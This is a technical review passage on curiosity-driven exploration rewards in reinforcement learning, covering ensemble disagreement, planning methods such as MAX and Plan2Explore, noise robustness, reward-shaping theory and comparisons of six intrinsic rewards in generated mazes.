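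The disagreement between real networks may never reach zero. If each model's prediction moves a fixed fraction η of the way towards each outcome drawn at random from the agent's experience, the prediction keeps fluctuating with variance ησ²/(2 − η). With η = 0.1, the disagreement about the noisier ball levels off at about 47. It falls further only if the learning rate falls or the training procedure averages out the fluctuations.

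The models in an ensemble are expected to converge only in the long run, and an agent that chooses its own data may spend most of its training before they do. This may help explain why the three-model ensemble in Kim and colleagues' simulated room fixated on noise in seven of eight tests, although in theory an agent rewarded for disagreement should ignore noise.

### Agreement without knowledge

Models can also make similar predictions about something they have not learned. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Disagreement measures only the second part, because the shared part cancels when the agent compares the models' predictions.

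When ensemble members share data, their disagreement can understate their uncertainty, as the lamp example shows. Suppose each member of a large ensemble resamples the eight recorded presses and estimates the probability of light by counting, with the same starting counts as before. Every resample of the lamp's results contains eight "on"s, so every member forecasts 0.9 and the disagreement is exactly zero. For the coin, the resamples differ, and the members' forecasts diverge from their combined forecast by an average of 0.060 bits.

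| | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected gain | 0.061 bits | 0.069 bits |
| Gain estimated by the ensemble | 0 bits | 0.060 bits |

Resampling captures the uncertainty about the coin well but none of the uncertainty about the lamp, because it only draws from outcomes the agent has already seen. Different starting weights also make neural networks disagree, but this disagreement may be too large or too small.

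A shared architecture causes a similar problem. Five models that can only add up the separate effects of two switches would all predict a probability of one half that the hallway light is on. Because the models agree, the agent would stop exploring the light, although a better model could predict it every time.

### Planning towards disagreement

An agent that computes its reward only after acting must visit a place before it can find out that the place is informative. By the time its policy has learned to return there, the model may have nothing left to learn from it. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) calls this problem over-commitment. Its method, MAX, uses the ensemble to plan a route to informative places before the agent has visited them.

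MAX's models output probabilities, so the agent can subtract the noise that the models already expect. If model k predicts the distribution p_k for the next state, the reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

u(s, a) = H( (1/K) Σ p_k ) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

This is the identity for expected information gain, with the K models in place of all possible values of θ. If every model gives heads a probability of one half, both terms are one bit and the reward is zero. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, their combined forecast is still one half, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the reward is 0.53 bits. The reward cannot exceed log₂ K bits, or 2.3 bits for five models, however little the agent knows.

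When the predictions are Gaussian, the entropy of their mixture has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore use Rényi's quadratic entropy, −ln ∫ p(x)² dx, which does have one. They also move each predicted variance 90% of the way to a fixed upper limit, so that the agent does not waste effort matching tiny variances. This weakens the correction for noise. If the limit is 1, for example, predicted variances of 0.01 and 0.5 become 0.901 and 0.95, so a fifty-fold difference in noise almost disappears.

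At each step, the agent treats its ensemble as a simulated world:

1. It starts the simulation from its current state.
2. For each imagined step, it picks one of the models at random to supply the next state.
3. It finds a policy that collects as much u as possible in the simulation.
4. It takes an action from that policy in the real environment, records the result and retrains the models.

In practice, the agent can save computation by replanning and retraining less often.

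Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which "left" and "right" had swapped effects in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two agents using other exploration methods had covered only 40% after 60 episodes. The comparison favours MAX somewhat, because the other agents were also trying to collect the task's reward. When one end of the chain behaved randomly, MAX slowed down but still explored everything. MAX also controlled a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with a little noise. It reached the far end in 40 episodes, while agents that did not plan had got about halfway.

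Shyam and colleagues also point out that the agent adds up the value of imagined steps as if it would learn nothing along the way. As a result, it may plan to move back and forth between two uncertain states when it could visit many different ones. Sun and colleagues' shortcut also overvalues repetition, because it treats the agent's beliefs as fixed.

**Planning from images.** *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) adapted this approach to camera images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model that compresses each image and predicts how the compressed state will change. Five small networks each predict the features of the next image from the compressed state and an action. The reward is the variance of their predictions. The agent trains its exploration policy entirely on imagined sequences of compressed states, without generating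 any images, and then uses the policy to collect more data.

Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from expected information gain by assuming that every network's forecast has the same fixed variance. The second entropy in the formula is then constant, so the reward depends only on how much the networks' predictions differ. They point out that the method can still measure information about the average outcome when the noise varies. But the variance between predictions then overstates how informative a noisier outcome is compared with a less noisy one, as it does for the two balls.

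Plan2Explore was tested on 20 simulated control tasks, with three seeds each. The agent first explored without a task reward, then received a reward function and learned the task inside its world model. It outperformed the other agents that explored without a task reward, including a version of MAX adapted to images, and performed almost as well as an agent that had received the task's reward throughout. These results are strong evidence that one period of exploration can prepare an agent for many tasks, but weak evidence about how the method handles noise, because the physics in these tasks is deterministic.

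### A direct test of subtracting the noise

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which also contains the proof that the reward eventually vanishes, introduces an algorithm called Predictive Trajectory Sampling with Bayesian Exploration (PTS-BE). It generalises the planning methods above in two ways. The model can be an ensemble or any other type that represents uncertainty, and it predicts the task's reward as well as the next state. At regular intervals, the agent does the following:

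1. From its current state, it imagines K sequences of J steps, choosing actions with its current policy and drawing outcomes from the model.
2. It gives each imagined step the predicted task reward plus a weight times the expected information gain.
3. It improves the policy using only these imagined steps.
4. It updates the model with the real transitions it has collected.

The most useful test compares two rewards with the same ensemble and planner. One is the full entropy of the forecast, and the other is the expected information gain, which subtracts the part due to noise. The task was Mountain Car with random disturbances, either equally strong everywhere or stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. The agents had 1,000 steps, and the table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task.

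| Reward, with planning | Equal noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 10 | 8 |

The difference in both columns is unlikely to be due to chance. When the noise is equal everywhere, it adds the same constant to the entropy everywhere, so in theory both rewards should favour the same places. The paper suggests that information gain was still better because of errors in the learned variances. Twenty runs are too few to show whether varying noise widens the gap.

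Planning mattered as much as the reward. With equal noise, agents that received the same bonuses but learned only from real transitions never solved the task within 1,000 steps. But in a set of two-dimensional mazes, planning for the task's reward alone helped very little. Combining planning with information gain led to a large improvement, which was smallest in a maze without obstacles.

The paper also compares ensembles with Gaussian processes, which can compute their uncertainty exactly under their own assumptions. On a 50-state chain, Gaussian processes explored only marginally better than an ensemble. This suggests that errors in an ensemble's uncertainty estimates do little harm to exploration in a small, simple environment. It does not show how well ensembles represent uncertainty about images, where an exact comparison is impractical.

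### Balancing information against the task

The methods described so far either require the designer to choose how heavily to weight information gain against task reward, or separate exploration from the task altogether. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to adjust this weight automatically.

They start from soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for choosing varied actions. This makes it try things at random, whether or not it already knows what will happen. MaxInfoRL adds a second bonus for information, so the policy π maximises

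E[ Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a) ]

Here Q estimates future reward, the second term rewards variety, and I estimates information gain from an ensemble that predicts the next state and the task's reward:

I(s, a) = Σ_j log(1 + v_j(s, a)/σ²)

For each predicted number j, v_j is the variance among the models' predictions and σ² is the assumed noise variance. For a Gaussian belief about a single number, this formula gives twice the exact information gain, but halving the weight α₂ corrects for this.

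SAC adjusts α₁ to maintain a target level of variety. There is no obvious target for information, because the amount available depends on the task and falls as the agent learns. Sukhija and colleagues therefore keep a second copy of the policy that changes more slowly, and use its expected information gain as the target. α₂ rises when the current policy's expected information gain is below this target and falls when it is above. The target then declines as less information remains to be gained.

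Dividing by σ² should correct for noise, but Sukhija and colleagues set σ to 0.001 in all their experiments instead of learning it. Suppose two outcomes have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the agent has observed each 100 times. The variances among the models' predictions are then about 0.01 and 0.0001. With σ set to 0.001, the bonuses are 9.2 and 4.6, and the noisier outcome would need about a million observations before its bonus fell to 0.7. With the correct values of σ, both bonuses would already be 0.01. The setting caused no visible problem in their tests, which used standard simulated physics without added noise, but it removes much of the protection against noise that information gain is supposed to provide.

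In those tests, with five seeds each, MaxInfoRL matched or outperformed every alternative on a range of simulated control tasks. The clearest results came from tasks that penalized large actions, which gives an agent an incentive to do nothing. SAC often learned to do nothing, especially when it had to balance a pole on a cart or make a robot walk. So did another method that automatically adjusts the weight of its exploration bonus, because it quickly reduced the bonus to zero. MaxInfoRL kept exploring and found better solutions. It also improved on DrQv2, a leading algorithm for learning from images, in making a simulated humanoid stand, walk and run.

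A large part of this improvement probably comes from having any well-balanced exploration bonus, rather than from information gain specifically. When Sukhija and colleagues replaced the ensemble of forward models with an ensemble of random network distillation predictors, the agent did less well than with forward models but still much better than SAC.

### Surprise about a hidden state

A belief about weights takes a lot of computation to update. A forward model with a latent variable z, which summarises what is happening in the environment, offers a cheaper quantity. The model forecasts z before an observation o arrives and revises the forecast afterwards. The reward is the size of the revision:

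r = D( q(z | past, o) ‖ p(z | past) )

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) introduced a reward of this type. One network can compute it for every transition, without an ensemble or a trial update of the weights.

However, this is information about the current state of the world, not about how the world works. Let z be whether the coin's light has come on. Before each press, the agent gives this a probability of one half, and afterwards it knows the outcome, so the reward is one bit. The reward stays at one bit even when the agent knows the coin's θ perfectly. If z records the random outcome, the reward equals the surprisal of the noise.

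Whether z records the noise depends on what the model has to predict. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, train their model to minimise

β · D( q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t) ) − E[ log p(o_{t+1} | z_t) ]

where q(z_t) takes the current observation into account and p(z_t) does not. The first term penalises the model for putting anything unexpected into z, so training favours this only if it helps to predict the next observation. A wall that changes to a new random colour at every step gives no clue to its next colour. The model therefore has no reason to record the colour, and the agent gets no lasting reward for looking at it.

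Tinker and colleagues tested the idea in a T-shaped maze. The left exit was close and always gave a reward of 1. The right exit was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave a reward of either 0 or 10 with equal probability, averaging 5. In the noisy version, walls near the left exit changed colour at random. They trained 360 agents of each of six types, with and without the noise, for 500 episodes. Each type either had or lacked a bonus for varied actions, and had a curiosity reward based on prediction error, one based on the hidden state, or no curiosity reward.

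Agents with both a curiosity reward and a bonus for varied actions found the better exit most often, and agents with neither found it least often. The noise significantly reduced the success of agents rewarded for prediction error, some of which circled near the changing walls. It did not harm agents rewarded for surprise about the hidden state. With 360 agents of each type, these differences are much more reliable than those in most studies of curiosity.

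The result may not extend to noise that lasts. Suppose a television shows a random channel until the agent presses the button again. The current picture then predicts the next one well, so the model has to record the channel in z. With 30 equally likely channels, each press would produce a revision of about 4.9 bits, however long the agent had been watching. Tinker and colleagues limit the reward to 1 per step, which would reduce the attraction but not remove it. Disagreement among models would eventually fall to zero here if they all learned the average picture, because the agent would have nothing more to learn about the button.

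### The cost of several models

Training an ensemble of forward models takes several times the computation of training one. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an ensemble with 26.47 million parameters to the single forward model used by prediction-error methods, which had 2.65 million. Plan2Explore reduces the extra computation by adding only small networks to one large shared world model, but any mistakes in the shared features affect all of the networks.

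MaxInfoRL's extra training time depended heavily on the software. Training for 100,000 steps took 39 minutes instead of 17 in one implementation and 7.3 minutes instead of 5.6 in another. Planning adds more computation, since MAX and PTS-BE have to simulate many futures as well as train their models.

Reducing the number of models can make the estimate much worse. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) compares MAX with a single network that judges how realistic a prediction looks. MAX explored better with 16 or more models, but the single network was significantly better when the ensemble was small. Pathak and colleagues and Sekar and colleagues both used only five models.

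Other methods try to get varied predictions from one network. Dropout switches off random parts of the network for each prediction, and the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses both as alternatives to a 32-model version of MAX. Pathak and colleagues found that dropout did worse than an ensemble in Atari tests with an unreliable controller. They took this as a sign that dropout may not estimate uncertainty well.

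Gaussian processes don't need an ensemble, but the training time of an exact one grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses an approximation built from a small set of representative points, and recommends methods like its own mainly where real experience is hard to collect. In a fast simulator, an agent may learn more by using the same computation to take extra steps with a simpler bonus.

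## Failures that do not come from noise

An agent that could filter out randomness perfectly would ignore the noisy television, but it could still spend all its time learning useless facts or neglect the task it was built for.

### Learnable but worthless detail

An agent might read a 500-page phone book in which each page lists 100 random seven-digit numbers that never change. No page helps the agent predict another. When it first opens a page, it faces 700 unknown digits, or 2,325 bits of surprisal. Once it has memorised the page, the surprisal is zero.

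All three rewards encourage the agent to keep reading. Prediction error stays high until the model has memorised the page, and learning progress adds up to 2,325 bits as the surprisal falls to zero. For an agent with exact beliefs, the first reading also yields an information gain of 2,325 bits, over 500 times what it would expect from pressing an unknown switch a thousand times. Subtracting the noise floor makes no difference, because the floor is zero. The whole book yields almost 1.2 million bits, and the reward runs out only when the agent has memorised every page.

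Schmidhuber's compression progress counts the length of the model, which helps a little. A page read once then brings no reward, like a memorised coin toss. But if the agent reads the page again, one stored copy can replace both readings, and the agent is rewarded for the 2,325 bits this saves.

These rewards measure how much the agent learns, regardless of whether the knowledge is useful. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell point out in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) that information gain can distract an agent when the environment has many irrelevant dynamics to learn about. They define the value of information as the extra return an ideal agent can expect because of what it has observed. The information in a phone book, for example, has no value unless the task involves making a call. Calculating this value requires a task and a realistic prior over environments, so it is easier to use to judge other rewards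 than as a reward itself.

When an agent has no single task, a designer can supply an outside judgement of which tasks are worth learning. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, chose training tasks for an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 numerical variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. Selecting tasks by learning progress, measured here as the change in the agent's success rate, can avoid tasks that are too hard but not endless variations on easy ones. OMNI therefore prompts a language model to pick the tasks that people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the sampling weight of the others by 0.001. If the 15 tasks and their 90 variations all showed equal progress, this would cut the variations' share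 of training from 86% to 0.6%.

OMNI outperformed both learning progress alone and uniform random choice. The test favoured it, though, because the distractions were repetitive in a way that a language model easily recognises. The signal also no longer comes only from the agent's own experience, since it relies on judgements derived from human writing.

### Cheap variety in the agent's own body

An agent with a complicated body can get stuck exploring its own movements. Hadi's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* reports on a talk in which Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed a video of a simulated swimmer with ICM's prediction-error reward. The swimmer twitched its joints in place and never approached a ball it could have played with. The explanation given is that twitching produced enough prediction error to occupy the world model, so nothing pushed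 the policy towards more structured behaviour.

In a physics simulator, the forces on a joint determine how it moves, so an agent can learn to predict the results of its own twitching. But a swimmer with five joints has 100,000 postures even if each joint has only ten possible angles, and differences in speed add more states. The swimmer can try new postures wherever it is, whereas reaching the ball takes coordinated movement over a distance, and discounting reduces the value of later rewards. We can't tell from one video how common the problem is, and agents with simpler bodies may avoid it. Haber and colleagues' agent, which could only move, turn and push things, did go on to seek out objects.

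In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that compares the agent's present surroundings with ones it already knows. They wanted to reproduce a behaviour of larval zebrafish. In earlier experiments, Mu and colleagues held a fish's head still while moving stripes simulated a current. When swimming had no effect on the stripes, the fish alternated between struggling and giving up.

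Their method, 3M-Progress, works as follows:

1. The agent learns a forward model in an environment where it can swim freely. It practises swimming to a target and resting there. This model then stays fixed.
2. In the simulated experiment, where swimming has no effect, the agent learns a second forward model.
3. At each step, it computes the mismatch ε, the squared distance between the two models' predictions.
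4. It receives the reward |ε̂ − ε|, where ε̂ is a running average of the mismatch.

Suppose the mismatch is 1 when the agent swims, because the fixed model predicts movement and the new one does not, and 0 when it rests. If the agent always does the same thing, the average catches up and the reward falls to zero. If it keeps alternating, the average stays near one half and the agent earns about 0.5 per step. This reward does not fade as the agent learns, because the first model never changes. (The published formula gives the newest mismatch 99% of the weight in the average, which would leave the average almost no memory. Keller and colleagues describe a slow average, so they probably meant 1%.)

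Agents with 3M-Progress learned to switch between swimming and resting within 10 million steps, while agents rewarded through ICM, RND, ensemble disagreement or γ-progress settled into constant activity or constant passivity. Keller and colleagues also compared the agents' internal activity with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes (non-neuronal brain cells). They matched each recorded cell with the single artificial unit that correlated with it best. The 3M-Progress agent captured nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to explain, although it had never trained on brain data.

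The match with the fish's brain activity is weaker evidence than it sounds. As Hadi notes, two underlying patterns account for nearly all of that activity during this behaviour, and ICM predicted about 60% of the neural variation while getting the behaviour wrong. The behavioural result is more convincing, but it is partly due to the earlier training, which gave only the 3M-Progress agent a model of both swimming and resting.

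The method might also stop twitching. If the fixed model already predicts how the joints move, twitching should produce little mismatch. But the main experiment held the swimmer's head in place and gave the swimmer nothing to visit, so the experiment does not show whether a free swimmer would go to the ball.

### Detachment

An agent can also use up the intrinsic reward along a path before exploring the area beyond it. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment and describe an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. By then it has forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the west maze, and the half it explored no longer offers much reward, so it has little incentive to return. Unlike an agent in a sink state, which cannot leave, this agent could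 still reach the unexplored area.

The agent must cross familiar squares with small bonuses to reach new squares with large ones, and it has no record of rewards it has never received. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) makes the general point that the reward becomes attached to things already observed rather than to novelty itself. Aubret and colleagues add that an agent has trouble keeping an accurate value estimate for a distant area it is not visiting.

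The obvious fixes have drawbacks. If the reward slowly grows back, the agent may return to the west maze, but the same sequence can then repeat. Storing old experience could preserve the route, but the store would have to be large, which can make training unstable.

Go-Explore remembers the places themselves:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one "cell". An archive records every cell reached so far and a route to it.
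2. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
3. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. It explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive.

A second phase trains a policy to imitate the best routes, so that it can cope with an unreliable controller. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that this approach averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On *Pitfall!*, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions, it averaged 6,954.

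These scores don't prove that detachment held the earlier methods back, because returning before exploring also solves a second problem, which Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment. Agents usually explore by adding random actions, and these can take them off a known route. If a route needs 100 exact moves and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it in fewer than 1% of attempts.

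The direct evidence is for derailment. In a simulated task, a robot arm with a count-based bonus had to put an object on a shelf, and it never succeeded in a billion frames. All 20 runs discovered how to grasp the object, but 18 of them recorded at least ten times as many touches as grasps, even though the rarer grasps earned a larger bonus. Detachment remains a hypothesis in these large tasks, but Sun and colleagues' Q-learning agent shows the same mechanism on a tiny scale. It lost its reward for entering a predictable corridor before it learned where the corridor led.

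### Forgetting and relearning

Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) reports that it also affects the models behind prediction-based rewards. It suggests that researchers had overlooked the problem because most environments return the agent to the same starting point after each episode.

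Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms. Practice in one room lowers the model's error there from 10 to 2, while the error in the other room climbs back to 10. A reward for prediction error is therefore high again each time the agent returns to a room. A reward for learning progress depends on how the agent counts increases in error. The table gives the total reward for one full cycle, in which the agent learns and forgets each room once, with progress measured separately in each room and then added together.

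| Kind of progress | Gains | Losses | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 8 + 8 | −8 − 8 | 0 |
| Clipped at zero | 8 + 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Absolute | 8 + 8 | 8 + 8 | 32 |

Signed progress adds up to the error at the start minus the error at the end, so it totals zero over a cycle that returns the error to its starting value. Clipping negative progress to zero removes the penalty when the error rises again, so the agent can earn a reward of 16 on every round without predicting any better than it did after the first.

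Signed progress stops the agent from profiting by forgetting and relearning only if it counts the increase in error caused by forgetting. γ-progress compares the current model with a slow copy on whatever the agent is currently seeing. During a long absence, the slow copy forgets the first room too, so both models have an error near 10 when the agent returns. The current model then improves first, and the agent collects the reward again. Schmidhuber's confidence module keeps a separate estimate of the error in each situation. If that estimate is still 2 when the agent returns to an error of 10, the agent receives a negative reward that cancels the reward it then gets from relearning. This works only if the module has not forgotten its estimate.

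Discounting creates another loophole. If the agent learns a room now and forgets it 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the loss from 8 to 2.9, leaving a profit of 5.1. The designer can close this loophole by changing the reward to

r = e − γe′

where e is the error before a step and e′ is the error after it. The discounted total for a cycle is then the same as if the agent had learned nothing and forgotten nothing.

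Relearning is sometimes worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues deliberately use absolute progress so that training returns to tasks at which the agent is getting worse. In their system, progress only determines which task comes next. The agent's own reward comes from completing the task, so it gains nothing by forgetting.

A better remedy is to prevent the forgetting. Tables of counts keep what they have recorded, and Oudeyer and colleagues' robot had a separate predictor for each region, so practice in one region could not damage the predictor for another. However, separate predictors cannot share what they learn.

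### Conflict with the task

An agent with a bonus maximises the sum of the bonus and the task reward, and the policy that does this may not be the best one for the task. Lidayan and colleagues show this in a world of eight positions, with a noisy television near the start and the task reward at the far end. When they gave prediction error a large enough weight, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. A perfect noise filter would solve this case, but any bonus that lasts can have the same effect, even if it comes from something learnable, such as a phone book the agent has not finished learning.

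In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how desirable the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the television has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.9. Walking up to the television gives a bonus of 9, and each later step spent there gives −1. With discounting, those later steps sum to −9 if the agent stays forever, so its total bonus is 0. In general, the potentials cancel in a telescoping sum, and the discounted total is −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the bonus cannot make one policy better than another.

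Intrinsic rewards don't fit this formula directly, because they depend on the agent's past observations as well as its current state. Lidayan and colleagues therefore treat learning as part of the decision problem. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is then a policy, since it chooses an action for every possible history, and the best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

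Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. Moving to a nearby bush uses 5 units. The bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 units per step and otherwise provides none. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while trying the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth 600. But an algorithm that compares only fixed plans ignores what the caterpillar could learn at the bush. It values going there and staying at 280, so the caterpillar never leaves the weed. Many standard algorithms omit the value of information in this way, and Lidayan and colleagues argue that rewards for curiosity help by making up for it.

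Their definition of that value can give a negative number even when checking was the right decision. A caterpillar that has found the bush empty and returned to the weed can expect 420, down from 600 at the outset, so the value of its information is −180. This happens because the definition mixes what the caterpillar gained by finding out with how good the news was.

The 1999 result also holds in this larger problem. If φ depends on the history h, a bonus of γφ(h′) − φ(h) leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that any bonus without this form changes the best algorithm in at least one possible environment.

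This theorem applies to systems that search for good learning algorithms. An ordinary agent instead looks for a good policy for the next episode, and the potential left at the end of an episode can still favour one policy over another. Lidayan and colleagues show that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if φ never falls and has an upper limit, because its increases must then shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length.

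They count information gain among the rewards that naturally meet these conditions, but it does not always meet them. If φ is the agent's certainty, measured as the negative entropy of its beliefs, one unexpected observation can lower it. For example, an agent that has always seen a lamp light can become less certain when the lamp stays dark. If θ is continuous, certainty also has no upper limit. A designer could fix both problems by setting φ to the highest certainty reached so far, up to a fixed cap.

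Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea in Mountain Car, where the car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The task's reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

- A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus.
- Using the current distance as a potential removed this incentive but did not help the car learn, possibly because it lost the bonus each time it rolled back.
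- Using the greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed, helped it reach the goal sooner without changing the best policy.

As the difference between the last two results shows, the theorem guarantees that a bonus will not mislead the agent in the end, but not that the bonus will be useful or that the agent will stop being misled soon. For example, a potential that counts memorised phone numbers meets both conditions, but an agent could still read most of the phone book before turning to its task.

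Another approach is to adjust the weight of the bonus during training, as Sukhija and colleagues do in MaxInfoRL. A designer can also train two policies, one that explores and one that learns the task from the collected data, using only the task's reward. The bonus then can't change what the second policy is trained to maximise, but that policy has to learn from behaviour unlike its own. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) tested, with three seeds, an exploring policy that received no task reward. The two policies differed more than when the explorer received both rewards. The task policy still solved one small test world, DeepSea, but in a harder one, Hallway, the difference appeared to harm its training.

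## Comparisons in small worlds

When a curious agent explores badly, the cause may be its reward, planner, neural network or settings. Sun and colleagues' Q-learning agent, for example, had a sound reward but never got past a corridor. Small worlds with a limited number of states remove most causes other than the reward. The agent can keep an exact table of its experience and compute a nearly optimal plan after every step, so researchers can give several agents the same model and planner and change only the reward. They also know the true transition probabilities, so they can measure how accurate each agent's model has become.

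### Six rewards in generated mazes

In 2025, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared six intrinsic rewards in worlds of 100 states. A program builds each world by laying out a maze and turning some of its states into rooms, which are small grids of connected states. There are four types of room:

- Neutral rooms have no special features.
- Sink rooms have many one-way connections leading in from elsewhere, so they are easy to enter and hard to leave. The start of a video game is a sink if dying sends the player back there.
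- Source rooms have many one-way connections leading out to the rest of the world, like an airport.
- In stochastic rooms, an action can take the agent to a random neighbouring state.

The standard worlds have four rooms of 16 states each and 36 corridor states. They come in five classes. One has only neutral rooms, three have a single sink, source or stochastic room respectively, and a mixed class has one room of each type. A sink or source room has 50 extra connections.

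| Reward | The agent earns most when |
|---|---|
| Novelty | it has rarely visited the new state |
| Surprise | its model gave the transition a low probability |
| Information gain | the transition changes its model's forecast a lot |
| Empowerment | the new state offers many actions with different, predictable outcomes |
| Maximum occupancy principle (MOP) | both the transition and its own choice of action were unlikely |
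| Successor-predecessor exploration (SPIE) | the new state is easy to reach from the last one but hard to reach from elsewhere |

Here, "surprise" means surprisal, and "information gain" means the change in the forecast, not in the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. Both changes shrink towards zero as the agent gathers data.

Every agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting, starting from a prior with the weight of one observation that treats all 100 states as equally likely. After each step it recalculates the value of its actions, counting a reward 50 steps away at half its value. It favours actions with higher values but chooses with some randomness, and Gruaz and colleagues tuned the amount of randomness separately for each combination of reward, class and measure of success.

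They used three such measures: the share of states the agent has found, the accuracy of its estimated probabilities, and how evenly it spreads its visits. Even visits matter in a world that may change, because they minimise the average time before the agent returns to a state. With perfectly even visits, it returns to each of the 100 states every 100 steps on average. If it spends half its time in ten of them, the average return time over all states rises to 164 steps.

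### Which reward did best

Gruaz and colleagues ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each class. Agents rewarded for novelty consistently spread their visits most evenly across states. Agents rewarded for surprise or information gain usually learned the most accurate models and did well at finding states, but the ranking depended on the world's layout.

In sink worlds, the novelty-seeking agent was best at finding states. An agent that seeks surprise or information favors untried actions, many of which lead back to the sink, while a novelty-seeking agent avoids the sink once it has been there often. In source worlds, avoiding frequently visited rooms made the novelty-seeking agent's model worse, because learning where all 50 extra connections lead requires many visits to the source room.

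A separate test varied the layout. With the states in a single line and many connections back to a sink, novelty and SPIE were among the best rewards. When the line became a branching tree, they were among the worst for finding states and for model accuracy. The novelty-seeking agent sometimes took a known route to a rarely visited state when it could have tried an unknown action, so it missed whole branches. This result also bears on an earlier psychology experiment by Xu and colleagues, which found that novelty best explained how people explored, but in an environment that closely resembled the single line.

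Empowerment performed badly in every world. An agent that has tried none of the actions in a state makes the same prediction for all of them, so it estimates that it has no control there and avoids the state. Research on empowerment usually assumes that the agent already knows how the world works, and this result is little evidence of how useful empowerment is to such an agent.

To see how far the results generalise, Gruaz and colleagues created 135 further classes by varying the branching and the number and size of the rooms. On average, information gain was best for finding states and for model accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. They rescaled the scores within each class so that the best of the six rewards got 0 and the worst got 1. The rescaled scores are good for comparing rewards across classes, but they don't show how large the differences were.

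An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best single reward on all three measures and occasionally beat it. The sizes of the two rewards may explain this. When an action always has the same result, the first try changes the forecast by 0.93 bits and the second by only 0.08. A state visited half as often as another earns one extra bit of novelty, however long the agent has been exploring. The mix therefore gives untried actions and rare states similar weight at first, and novelty dominates as information gain shrinks.

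The same pattern appeared when the agents had to find a task reward. Information gain was best when the reward was present from the start, and when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location. Novelty was best when the agent had to find the late reward itself. A mix with three-quarters of the weight on information gain did nearly as well as the best intrinsic reward in all three cases.

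### Similar signals, different behaviour

Surprise worked well early on, even in worlds with a stochastic room. An untried action has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, because the prior gives each of the 100 states the same probability. A random move among four neighbours has a surprisal of only about two bits once the agent knows the odds. Noise in such a world cannot give a higher average reward than an untried action, because the first forecast is already as uncertain as possible. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, which may make a confident forecast about something unfamiliar.

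As the untried actions ran out, noise became the best remaining source of surprise. In runs of 10,000 steps in mixed worlds, surprise-seeking agents eventually spent much of their time in the stochastic room. The agents seeking information gain had little reward left anywhere, so they began to behave like agents acting at random. Such agents mostly stay in the sink, which explains the uneven visits.

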